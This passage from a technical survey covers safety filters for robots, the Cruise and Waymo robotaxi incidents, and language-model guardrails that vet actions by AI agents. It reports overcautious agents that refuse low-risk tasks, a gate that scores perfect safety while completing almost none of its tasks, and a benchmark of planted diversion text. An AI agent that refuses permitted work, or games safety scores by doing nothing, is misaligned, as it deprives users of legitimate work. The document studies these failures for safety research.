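Calibrating on spills requires recordings of spills. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses hazards that are absent from the training data. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid a rectangular area, but its world model has not learned what happens when the car enters. Given actions that steer the car into the rectangle, the model predicts that the car will jump back out to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction can approve the manoeuvre.

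The predicted state after the jump looks normal, so a test of states alone could miss the problem. Seo and colleagues instead test each transition, a latent state paired with an action. They train an *ensemble*, a group of five or ten small neural networks that all predict the next latent state. The networks learn from the same data but start with different random weights. Their predictions tend to converge where there is plenty of data, but nothing in training makes them agree where there is none.

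Each network predicts a bell curve, $f_k$, with a mean and a variance. The researchers measure the disagreement among $K$ networks by mixing the curves together and comparing entropies:

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k)$$

Here $H$ is a form of entropy that is easy to compute for mixtures of bell curves. When two networks each predict a single number with a variance of 1, $u$ is 0 if their means are equal, about 0.12 if the means are 1 apart, and about 0.68 if they are 4 apart. If both networks predict the same very wide curve, $u$ is still 0. The second term subtracts this spread because it represents noise in the outcome, and $u$ is meant to flag a lack of knowledge.

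The filter counts a transition as unfamiliar if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\hat\epsilon$, which conformal calibration sets using runs held back from training. For a task with the block-stacking game Jenga, the researchers used 30 such runs. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of its transitions stayed below. They set the threshold to the 28th smallest of these 30 levels, since $0.9 \times 31$ rounds up to 28.

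The filter then treats unfamiliar transitions as failures by replacing the margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\hat\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier recognizes a failure or if the disagreement is above the threshold. The safety value follows from this margin as before, so the filter intervenes while the robot can still stay on familiar ground. If even the fallback action leads to too much disagreement, a further rule halts the robot so that a person can step in.

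In one test with the simulated car, all 1,000 training runs avoided the hazard, so the classifier had no failures to learn from. The filter still separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94%. Another test used training data from 1,000 expert runs that kept clear of an obstacle and 50 random runs. From 181 difficult starting positions, the filter kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a latent safety filter that ignored disagreement. When the researchers added 1,000 random runs instead of 50, both filters classified states equally well, which suggests that accounting for disagreement helped mainly where the data were sparse.

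The next test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| With a simpler measure that mixes in noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

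The simpler measure led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. This supports subtracting noise, at least when the robot has to finish its tasks.

A real arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 runs, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. 82% of these replays ended in failure with the filter that ignored disagreement, compared with 8% with the new filter. The new filter overrode 19% of the actions, and the older one overrode 8%. The tower was arranged as in training. The new filter isn't reliable for entirely different arrangements, although it can recognize them as unfamiliar and halt.

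### What the threshold guarantees

For a new run from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\Big(\text{at least a share } 1-\alpha_{\text{trans}} \text{ of transitions have } u \le \hat\epsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \alpha_{\text{cal}}$$

In the Jenga task, both $\alpha$ values were 0.1, so with a probability of at least 90%, the filter flags no more than a tenth of the transitions in a familiar run as exceeding the threshold.

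The guarantee doesn't bound how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. An infinitely high threshold would satisfy it but never flag anything. In the simulated car test with the unseen hazard, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognized from 95% to 43%. The guarantee still held, because raising the threshold can only make false alarms rarer. Seo and colleagues chose a threshold that worked well in their tests, and they describe the guarantee as covering one component of the filter, not the safety of the whole system.

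The calibration for the rice task bounds the opposite error, the share of spills that the filter misses. It uses recorded failures, so the bound holds only for spills like those. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of calibration in a filter whose specification the user can change while the robot is running. The user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter keeps the robot away from similar latent states. Calibration on labelled pairs of images determines how similar a state must be to count as a failure. It guarantees that the filter recognizes most such states, but not that the fallback policy avoids them. Using an image makes the specification much easier to extend, but a single image is a poor way to specify a harm that isn't visible.

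### When the whole ensemble agrees on a wrong forecast

Networks that learn from the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car driving through a slippery zone, where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in the 1,500 training runs. Disagreement among the ensemble's networks stayed low in the zone, and the car hit an obstacle when it used the filter from Seo and colleagues.

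Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the next image. This resembles the runtime check in ModelPlex, but with a learned model instead of a verified one. The filter draws a region around the next predicted state, sized by recent errors, and judges the proposed action by the lowest safety value in that region. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the region expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time.

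The comparison works here because skidding changes the car's position, which appears in the image. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that a hidden quantity can cause a failure without any such trace. Their example has two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the encoder keeps only $x_1$. With one choice of constants, the system is safe as long as

$$h = 1 - x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$$

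The controller does nothing, $x_1$ stays at 0, and $x_2$ grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per second. If $x_2$ starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the system is safe forever. If it starts at 0.1, then

$$h(t) = 1 - 0.1\,e^{0.1t}$$

which becomes negative after about 23 seconds. In both runs the latent state is 0 throughout, and the model predicts this without error. Any check that works from the latent states and actions receives the same input in both runs, so it has to give the same answer. This applies to ensemble disagreement, which depends only on the latent state and the action, and also to Cao and Bansal's comparison.

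The ensemble can still fail to detect a hidden quantity that does affect the images. Suppose the wax's temperature determines whether it melts in the next few seconds. Networks that can't distinguish a hot pan from a cooler one may all learn the same wide range of outcomes, which the disagreement measure then subtracts as noise.

The impossibility proof depends on three conditions: the hidden variable has no influence on the latent state, it is unstable, and safety falls without limit as it grows. If the loss of safety is bounded, a filter can allow for the worst case. Mootz and colleagues define the required allowance as the *fiber defect*,

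$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z) - h(x)\big]$$

where $x$ ranges over all reachable physical states with the latent state $z$, and $x_z$ is one of them that serves as a reference. Suppose pans anywhere between 60 °C and 75 °C share a latent state, and $h$ is the number of degrees below the 72 °C limit. With a reference pan at 65 °C, $h(x_z)$ is 7. The hottest pan has $h = -3$, so the defect is 10 degrees. The filter needs a margin of 10 at the reference and has only 7, so it has to treat every pan with this latent state as too hot, including those at 60 °C.

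A second margin covers errors in the latent model's predictions. In tests on learned encoders for balancing a pole on a cart, the fiber defect showed which encoders allowed a useful guarantee, but the size of the prediction errors did not.

### How many safe actions the filter has to refuse

The fiber defect is hard to use in practice because computing it requires the true physical state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, proposed a measure that needs only recorded transitions with labels for safe and hazardous outcomes. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider a filter that gives one answer per cell. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous transition. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ hazardous transitions, it is

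$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose one cell holds 50 safe transitions and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe transitions and 5 hazards, and a third holds 20 safe transitions and 15 hazards. To accept no hazards, the filter must reject every transition in the second and third cells, including 50 of the 100 safe ones. The overlap is 50%, and no filter that makes one decision per cell can reject all the recorded hazards without rejecting at least that many safe transitions.

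The researchers tested the measure on a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The encoders received the ball's position and velocity, along with camera images that showed the block. One design added a safety classifier to a world model already trained without safety labels. Another trained the world model with the labels. A third left the world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder, trained only on the labels. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards.

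| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on existing world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filters blocked fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because their classifiers can distinguish transitions within a cell. Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%.

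The first filter did badly because its encoder discarded information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. To confirm this, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The first filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder was correct on both scenes in 86% of pairs.

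Calibration did not reveal the missing block. The first filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards, within the 2% target, but it accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The target is an average over all hazards, and most of the other hazards involved walls, which the filter could largely detect from the ball's position and velocity.

These results come from one maze and one world model, and the overlap depends on how finely the latent states are divided. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% when the researchers used 50 groups and 37% when they used 200. A separate encoder can recover only what the sensors record. It can restore a block that the world model discarded, but with colour images alone it could not distinguish two pans of wax that look the same at different temperatures.

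## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Her legs were visible to a camera, but the software was not tracking them. She survived, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management.

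Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and filed the resulting analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2024) merged the timelines in that analysis and drew safety lessons from them.

### What the software tracked

The table gives times in seconds relative to the moment when the robotaxi hit the woman.

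| Time | On the street | In the software |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | She walks towards the intersection | Classifies her as a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk against the signal | Soon predicts that she will cross the robotaxi's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She is in the next lane, ahead of the Nissan | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that are consistent with a collision |
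| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Still tracks her as a pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The Nissan carries her forward | Loses her, then tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands 6.5 metres in front of the robotaxi | Sends no braking command |
| −0.3 | She is lying in the lane | Classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | | Detects "occupied space" ahead and starts to brake |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h | Registers a side collision |
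| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | No longer tracks her |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Carries out a pullover |
| 5.8 | The car is dragging her | Detects a mismatch between wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

The planner checked the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan against the robotaxi's path and found no conflict. It did not check whether the two might collide with each other, although its forecasts suggested a collision almost two seconds before it happened. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor.

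Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, from about 9 to 22 km/h, while the woman was crossing its lane. The car correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived, but the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise. California law requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise take care.

According to Exponent, the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian only by commanding full braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. A human driver needs at least 1.1 seconds to react even to an expected hazard, and would then have needed another 1.1 seconds to brake, so a person would probably have hit her too. Koopman accepts that a person could not have reacted so fast, but points out that the industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than people. Braking even slightly earlier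 might have made the impact less severe.

### A pullover chosen for the wrong collision

There is a much stronger case against what the car did after the impact. Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it, and how severe the collision seemed. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person. The software registered this collision as a side impact, so it chose the less drastic response of driving to the outermost lane and stopping there.

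The software's error about the pedestrian's position affected this choice. Just before the impact, the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only one raised leg was still visible, bent out towards the next lane, and the tracking data placed her at the side of the car. The software had also stopped labelling her a pedestrian, but that did not affect the choice, because it treated every object as a possible person unless it was a vehicle or something equally large.

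The software also made an error about the car's position. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, which met the location requirement for the manoeuvre. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car might have stayed there despite the mistake about the collision.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side collision, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. The software represented the crash as a collision of this kind, with nobody under the car. Pulling over would have been safe if that had been correct, but the woman was under the car, and the maneuver injured her further.

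A simple calculation shows how much depends on her absence from the model. Suppose that standing in the lane carries a cost of 1, that dragging a person carries a cost of 1,000, and that $p$ is the probability that someone is under the car. Pulling over is the better choice only if

$$1000\,p < 1$$

The car had just tracked a pedestrian through a collision a few metres away, lost track of her, and then struck something that might have been a person. Any reasonable estimate of $p$, the probability that someone was under the car, would have been far above one in a thousand. If the model leaves out the possibility of a person under the car, $p$ is zero, and pulling over is the better choice however large a penalty the engineers set for dragging someone.

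Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Even without knowing where the woman was, such a driver would have known that she had been there a moment earlier, which was reason enough to look for her before driving on.

The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and does not require the risk to be minimal. He recommends that after a collision a car locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, and wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. Cruise's remote operators were connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had started moving again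 a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

### Which parts were gaps and which were errors

Before the impact, the model included the woman and the Nissan but lacked a coupling to represent how a collision between them could affect the robotaxi's path. Its horizon was long enough, since the forecasts extended past the moment when the woman's and the Nissan's paths met.

Most of the known failures after the impact were ordinary errors of perception and mapping. The software could distinguish frontal from side collisions but misclassified this one. The map had a label for the edge of the lane, but it was wrong. Better sensor coverage close to the car and a corrected map would address both errors without enlarging the model.

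It is less clear whether the software could represent a person under the car, and Koopman notes that parts of the public version of Exponent's analysis are heavily redacted. If the software could not, the person under the car was a missing variable, and the dragging was a missing effect of the pullover. The situation was probably also an uncovered region. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, which must be rare in driving data. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked her. Koopman replies that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

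The woman under the car affected things that the car measured, unlike the wet coat in the puddle example. Her legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her body also resisted the car's motion. One wheel slipped and began to rotate differently from the others, which the software treated as a sign that the car was no longer driving properly. This triggered a stop, but the car had already been moving for four seconds. Without the stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). Like the runtime test for the water tank, this check reacted only after the harm had begun.

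### The recall and the end of the service

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the car's pullover maneuver. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Cruise's lawyers later found that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video for officials but had not pointed out the dragging.

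In November, Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. It reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. After three weeks of work using past driving data and simulations, it estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between one such collision every two years and five a year across the fleet.

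The update corrected the car's response to this kind of collision. The recall report does not mention any change to how the car forecast collisions between other road users. The service did not last long enough to show whether the fix was sufficient. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its driving software remained on public roads.

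### Cautious cars that block a street together

If the car had waited for remote staff, it probably would not have dragged the woman. But waiting also has consequences, some of which appear only when many cars wait at once. Koopman suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving too soon. Two years later, robotaxis from its competitor Waymo blocked streets across San Francisco while they waited for remote help.

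On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city, as Fortune (2025) reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, a precaution from the company's early deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this precaution had worked in smaller outages, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But they sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

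Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that a car that has sent a request waits until somebody answers it, usually promptly. At about 5 p.m., it said, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Suppose that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, each car gets an answer almost at once. If the rate rises to 24, the queue grows by 4 a minute, and after half an hour it holds

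$$30 \times (24 - 20) = 120$$

cars. A car that joins it then will wait $120/20 = 6$ minutes. (The growth would slow eventually, because a waiting car sends no new requests.) Each car follows the rule that works on an ordinary day, and for any one of them stopping is the cautious choice. What changes is the cost of stopping, which depends on how many other cars have stopped. A model of one car and its surroundings does not contain that number. This is a missing coupling, and it runs through the queue for remote help as well as through the street.

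The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A car that gets an answer from staff still can't move if the car in front is waiting for its own, so staff may have to free the cars in a particular order. He argues that this is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported the second figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could stop several times. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals.

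The remaining stops mattered more to the city than the average. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports involved more than one car. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The phone line for emergency services was also overloaded, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on it, mostly on hold. The backlog cannot explain every incident, because firefighters met a Waymo blocking traffic near the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

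Waymo later blamed the backlog, though some experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connections. Waymo's explanation fits Koopman's view, quoted by Fortune, that this was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The situation was also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal regulator, told Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that California "loses power all the time". To expose the problem, Waymo would have had to simulate or rehearse an outage with hundreds of cars and a limited number of remote staff, because a test of one car at one dark signal would have found nothing wrong.

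Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. This gives each car information about the wider situation that it previously lacked, but only about power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Later that month, the mayor called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

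## Language-model forecasts used to vet the actions of software agents

In several of the earlier cases, the simulator left out something that most people could have named, such as a puddle or a rug. A language model asked what happens when a car drives fast through a puddle beside a pavement will usually mention the splash. This makes language models attractive as simulators for software agents, which are language models that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. The simulating model reads the task, the screen and the proposed action, and writes out the likely consequences, so nobody has to list the variables of a file system, an inbox and a payment page in advance. A gate then allows the action or returns it to the agent for revision.

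### How SafePred checks an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is setting up a Python environment for a project and changes the Python version in the computer's base environment to get the code running. This fixes the immediate problem, so a check limited to the current step would probably allow it. But package managers and critical services depend on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

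Before the agent starts, SafePred uses a language model to turn safety documents into a list of rules. It merges duplicates and adds a general rule that every action must serve the task. The check then runs as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A language model receives the action, the task, the rules, the agent's current plan, its last seven steps and a text description of the screen.
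3. The model writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term forecast, which covers whether the action advances the task and whether it creates obstacles that are hard to undo.
4. The model compares both forecasts with the rules and lists the rules that the action would violate. SafePred converts this list into a risk score $r$.
5. If $r \leq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and suggestions, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

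In one run, the agent was about to enter the placeholder "password" at an administrator prompt. The language model predicted that the password could end up in logs or shared code, and the agent stopped and waited for the user to type it.

SafePred's long-term forecast is a summary rather than a step-by-step simulation, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable. It nominally covers the rest of the task, but nothing makes the model account for any particular later event.

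The model boundary is also harder to locate than it was for the water tank. A language model may encode the general fact that changing the system's Python version breaks other programs, but it has no information about which programs run on this particular computer unless they appear in its input. *From Word to World* (2025), which studies language models as simulators of text-based environments, notes that the true state is richer than the text the agent receives. The text may leave out what the agent's credentials can reach, for example. The rules, like any specification, set a further limit. Chen and colleagues found that vague rules led to poor risk judgements, and they expect this even when the forecast is accurate.

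### What the SafePred tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks containing text planted to divert the agent. GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen3-Max generated the forecasts. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail, evaluates each step without a forecast.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
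|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred's agent broke fewer rules and also finished more tasks. A guardrail that only blocks actions is unlikely to help an agent finish more tasks, so the improvement probably came from the feedback, which in one case got the agent out of a loop of repeated, useless actions.

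There is much less evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these (93.2%) without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. When the researchers removed the long-term forecast, compliance fell to about 93%. The evidence that looking further ahead helps therefore comes from three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

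On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and roughly tripled the running time.

### SeerGuard and DreamGuard

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to phones, using a fairly small vision-language model trained to screen the user's instruction first and then check each action. Given a screenshot and a proposed tap, the model describes the screen it expects next in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task without giving the agent a chance to revise the action. The check takes about 1.7 seconds per action.

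On yes-or-no questions about the screen that would follow a single tap, the model was right 76% of the time and people were right 83% of the time.

Yu and colleagues tested the whole system on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks, using the score

$$\text{risk cost} = \alpha \cdot HC + (1-\alpha) \cdot LR$$

where $HC$ is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completed, $LR$ is the share of low-risk tasks that it refused, and $\alpha$ sets how much more the first mistake matters. With GPT-5.1 as the agent and $\alpha = 0.8$, SeerGuard reduced the cost from 0.301 to 0.145. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the cost fell only from 0.192 to 0.173. Solving the two equations for each condition gives the underlying rates. Completed high-risk tasks fell from 37% to 13%, while refusals of low-risk tasks rose from 1% to 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of a refusal, which is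 small for a text message and larger for an urgent payment.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses harms that build up over several steps, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. It forecasts with a latent state instead of written text. A language model converts the task, observations and actions into numbers, and a small network uses them to update and predict this state, much as the latent safety filters for robot arms do. DreamGuard uses the predicted state to compute one score for immediate danger and another for accumulating risk, then passes, holds or blocks the action.

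To train the second score, Lin and colleagues label the steps before a harmful action with

$$y = e^{-(k-1)/1.5}$$

where $k$ is the number of steps remaining. The label is 1 one step before the harmful action, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and zero earlier than that. On a benchmark designed for gradual risks, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96% of unsafe runs. On a benchmark of mostly immediate security hazards, it did so in 35%.

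A call takes about 25 milliseconds on average, while SafePred took more than seven seconds in the same tests. Lin and colleagues also ran several guardrails live on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless tasks with simulated tools.

| Guardrail | Unsafe tasks handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 94% |
| SafePred | 42% | 67% |
| DreamGuard | 73% | 90% |

SafePred did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, although the tasks and the agent were different. The design that makes DreamGuard fast also leaves it unable to suggest a safer action, and people can't read its forecast to see what it left out.

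### No forecast, an optional forecast or a binding gate

These tests compare complete systems, so they don't show how much the forecast itself contributes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the parts in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* by running four agent models in three settings. In the first, the agent had no external forecast, and in the second, it could request one and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate modelled on SafePred checked each eligible action and sent rejected ones back for revision. By default, the same model acted as agent and forecaster.

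One environment, HarnessAudit, has digital workflows with rules about permissions and who may see which information. Its safety and task-completion scores are out of 100. The other, IS-Bench, has simulated household tasks, and its column gives the percentage the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent model | Setting | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
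| Qwen3.5-27B | No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0 |
| | Optional forecast | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2 |
| | Binding gate | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | No forecast | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4 |
| | Optional forecast | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0 |
| | Binding gate | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No forecast | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3 |
| | Optional forecast | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9 |
| | Binding gate | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2 |
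| GPT-5.6-Terra | No forecast | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5 |
| | Optional forecast | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0 |
| | Binding gate | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0 |

The digital results are better for guardrails than the paper's title suggests. The binding gate raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points and barely affected completion for Qwen and Gemini. An organisation that handles confidential records might gladly accept that trade-off. But GLM's completion fell by more than 8 points. In the household tasks, the gate helped only Gemini, and an optional forecast did little to improve safety in either environment.

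The gate also increased token use. On digital workflows, the average task used about 850,000 tokens with the gate, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without a forecast. On household tasks, the ratio was 3.2. Each check repeats the rules and the history, and each rejected action requires a new proposal and another check.

A forecaster that is the same model as the agent might share its blind spots. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a model's verdict on an agent is weaker evidence if the two are not independent. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried other forecasters with Qwen as the agent. The gate raised the safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen checked itself, compared with 2.7 when Gemini was the forecaster and 3.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was. Independence may still be valuable, even though the other forecasters improved safety less here.

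### Accuracy hides missed risks at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs. Given the situation at one step, the forecaster had to judge whether the current action or a specified later action was risky. The later action could be up to the sixth action in the digital workflows and the third in the household tasks. *Recall* is the share of risky actions that the forecaster flags.

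At longer horizons, recall tended to fall while accuracy looked fairly stable. For example, suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky. For the current step, a forecaster flags 8 of the risky actions and wrongly flags 2 safe ones, so it is right in 96 cases and its recall is 80%. For a later step, it flags only 3 of the risky actions and 1 safe one, so it is still right in 92 cases, but its recall is 30%. The camera-only forecasts for the pan of wax had the same weakness, since most moments were safe.

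However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agent environments, kept a fairly steady recall when it judged the later action directly, and some other models' recall recovered at later steps. Simulating the intervening steps one at a time did not reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, it raised accuracy at the sixth action but lowered recall. *WMLLM* (2026) similarly summarises earlier research as showing that language models can predict well over short horizons but are less reliable over long ones without extra structure or training.

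This test is harder than a guardrail's task in one respect, because the forecaster must predict what the agent will do several steps later as well as whether it will be risky. A guardrail in use can check again when the agent proposes that later action. Poor long-range recall therefore matters most when an early action makes the harm unavoidable, as with the car that brakes too late to avoid the cliff.

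### Corrupted forecasts can preserve the safety gain

If the gate works because the agent learns what would go wrong, damaging the forecast should reduce safety. Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation with unrelated sentences, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. With Qwen on the digital workflows, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

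This is weaker evidence against forecasting than it may seem, because the gate could still use the forecaster's verdict of risky or safe. The researchers left that verdict in place in this test and in three others that deleted, garbled or padded the explanation. This test shows that Qwen's safety gain didn't depend on a meaningful explanation, but the drop in completion suggests that the explanation was useful for finding another way to do the job. With Gemini, deleting or garbling the explanation, or replacing it with unrelated text, lowered both the safety and completion scores.

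A fifth test reversed the verdict too, so the gate received "safe" for risky actions and "risky" for safe ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that completes almost no tasks has few opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

### Running the action in a sandbox first

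Zhao and colleagues then removed forecasting errors for the next step by carrying out the proposed action in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment containing a copy of the current state, and checking the real result against the rules. The live environment changed only if the gate approved the action.

| Agent model | Written forecast: safety / completion | Sandbox: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|
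| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The sandbox helped Gemini considerably, but it gave Qwen and GLM no more safety than a written forecast did. All three agents still committed violations later in their runs. The scores don't show how many of these happened because the safety checks in the sandbox were incomplete and how many because the harm lay beyond the tested step.

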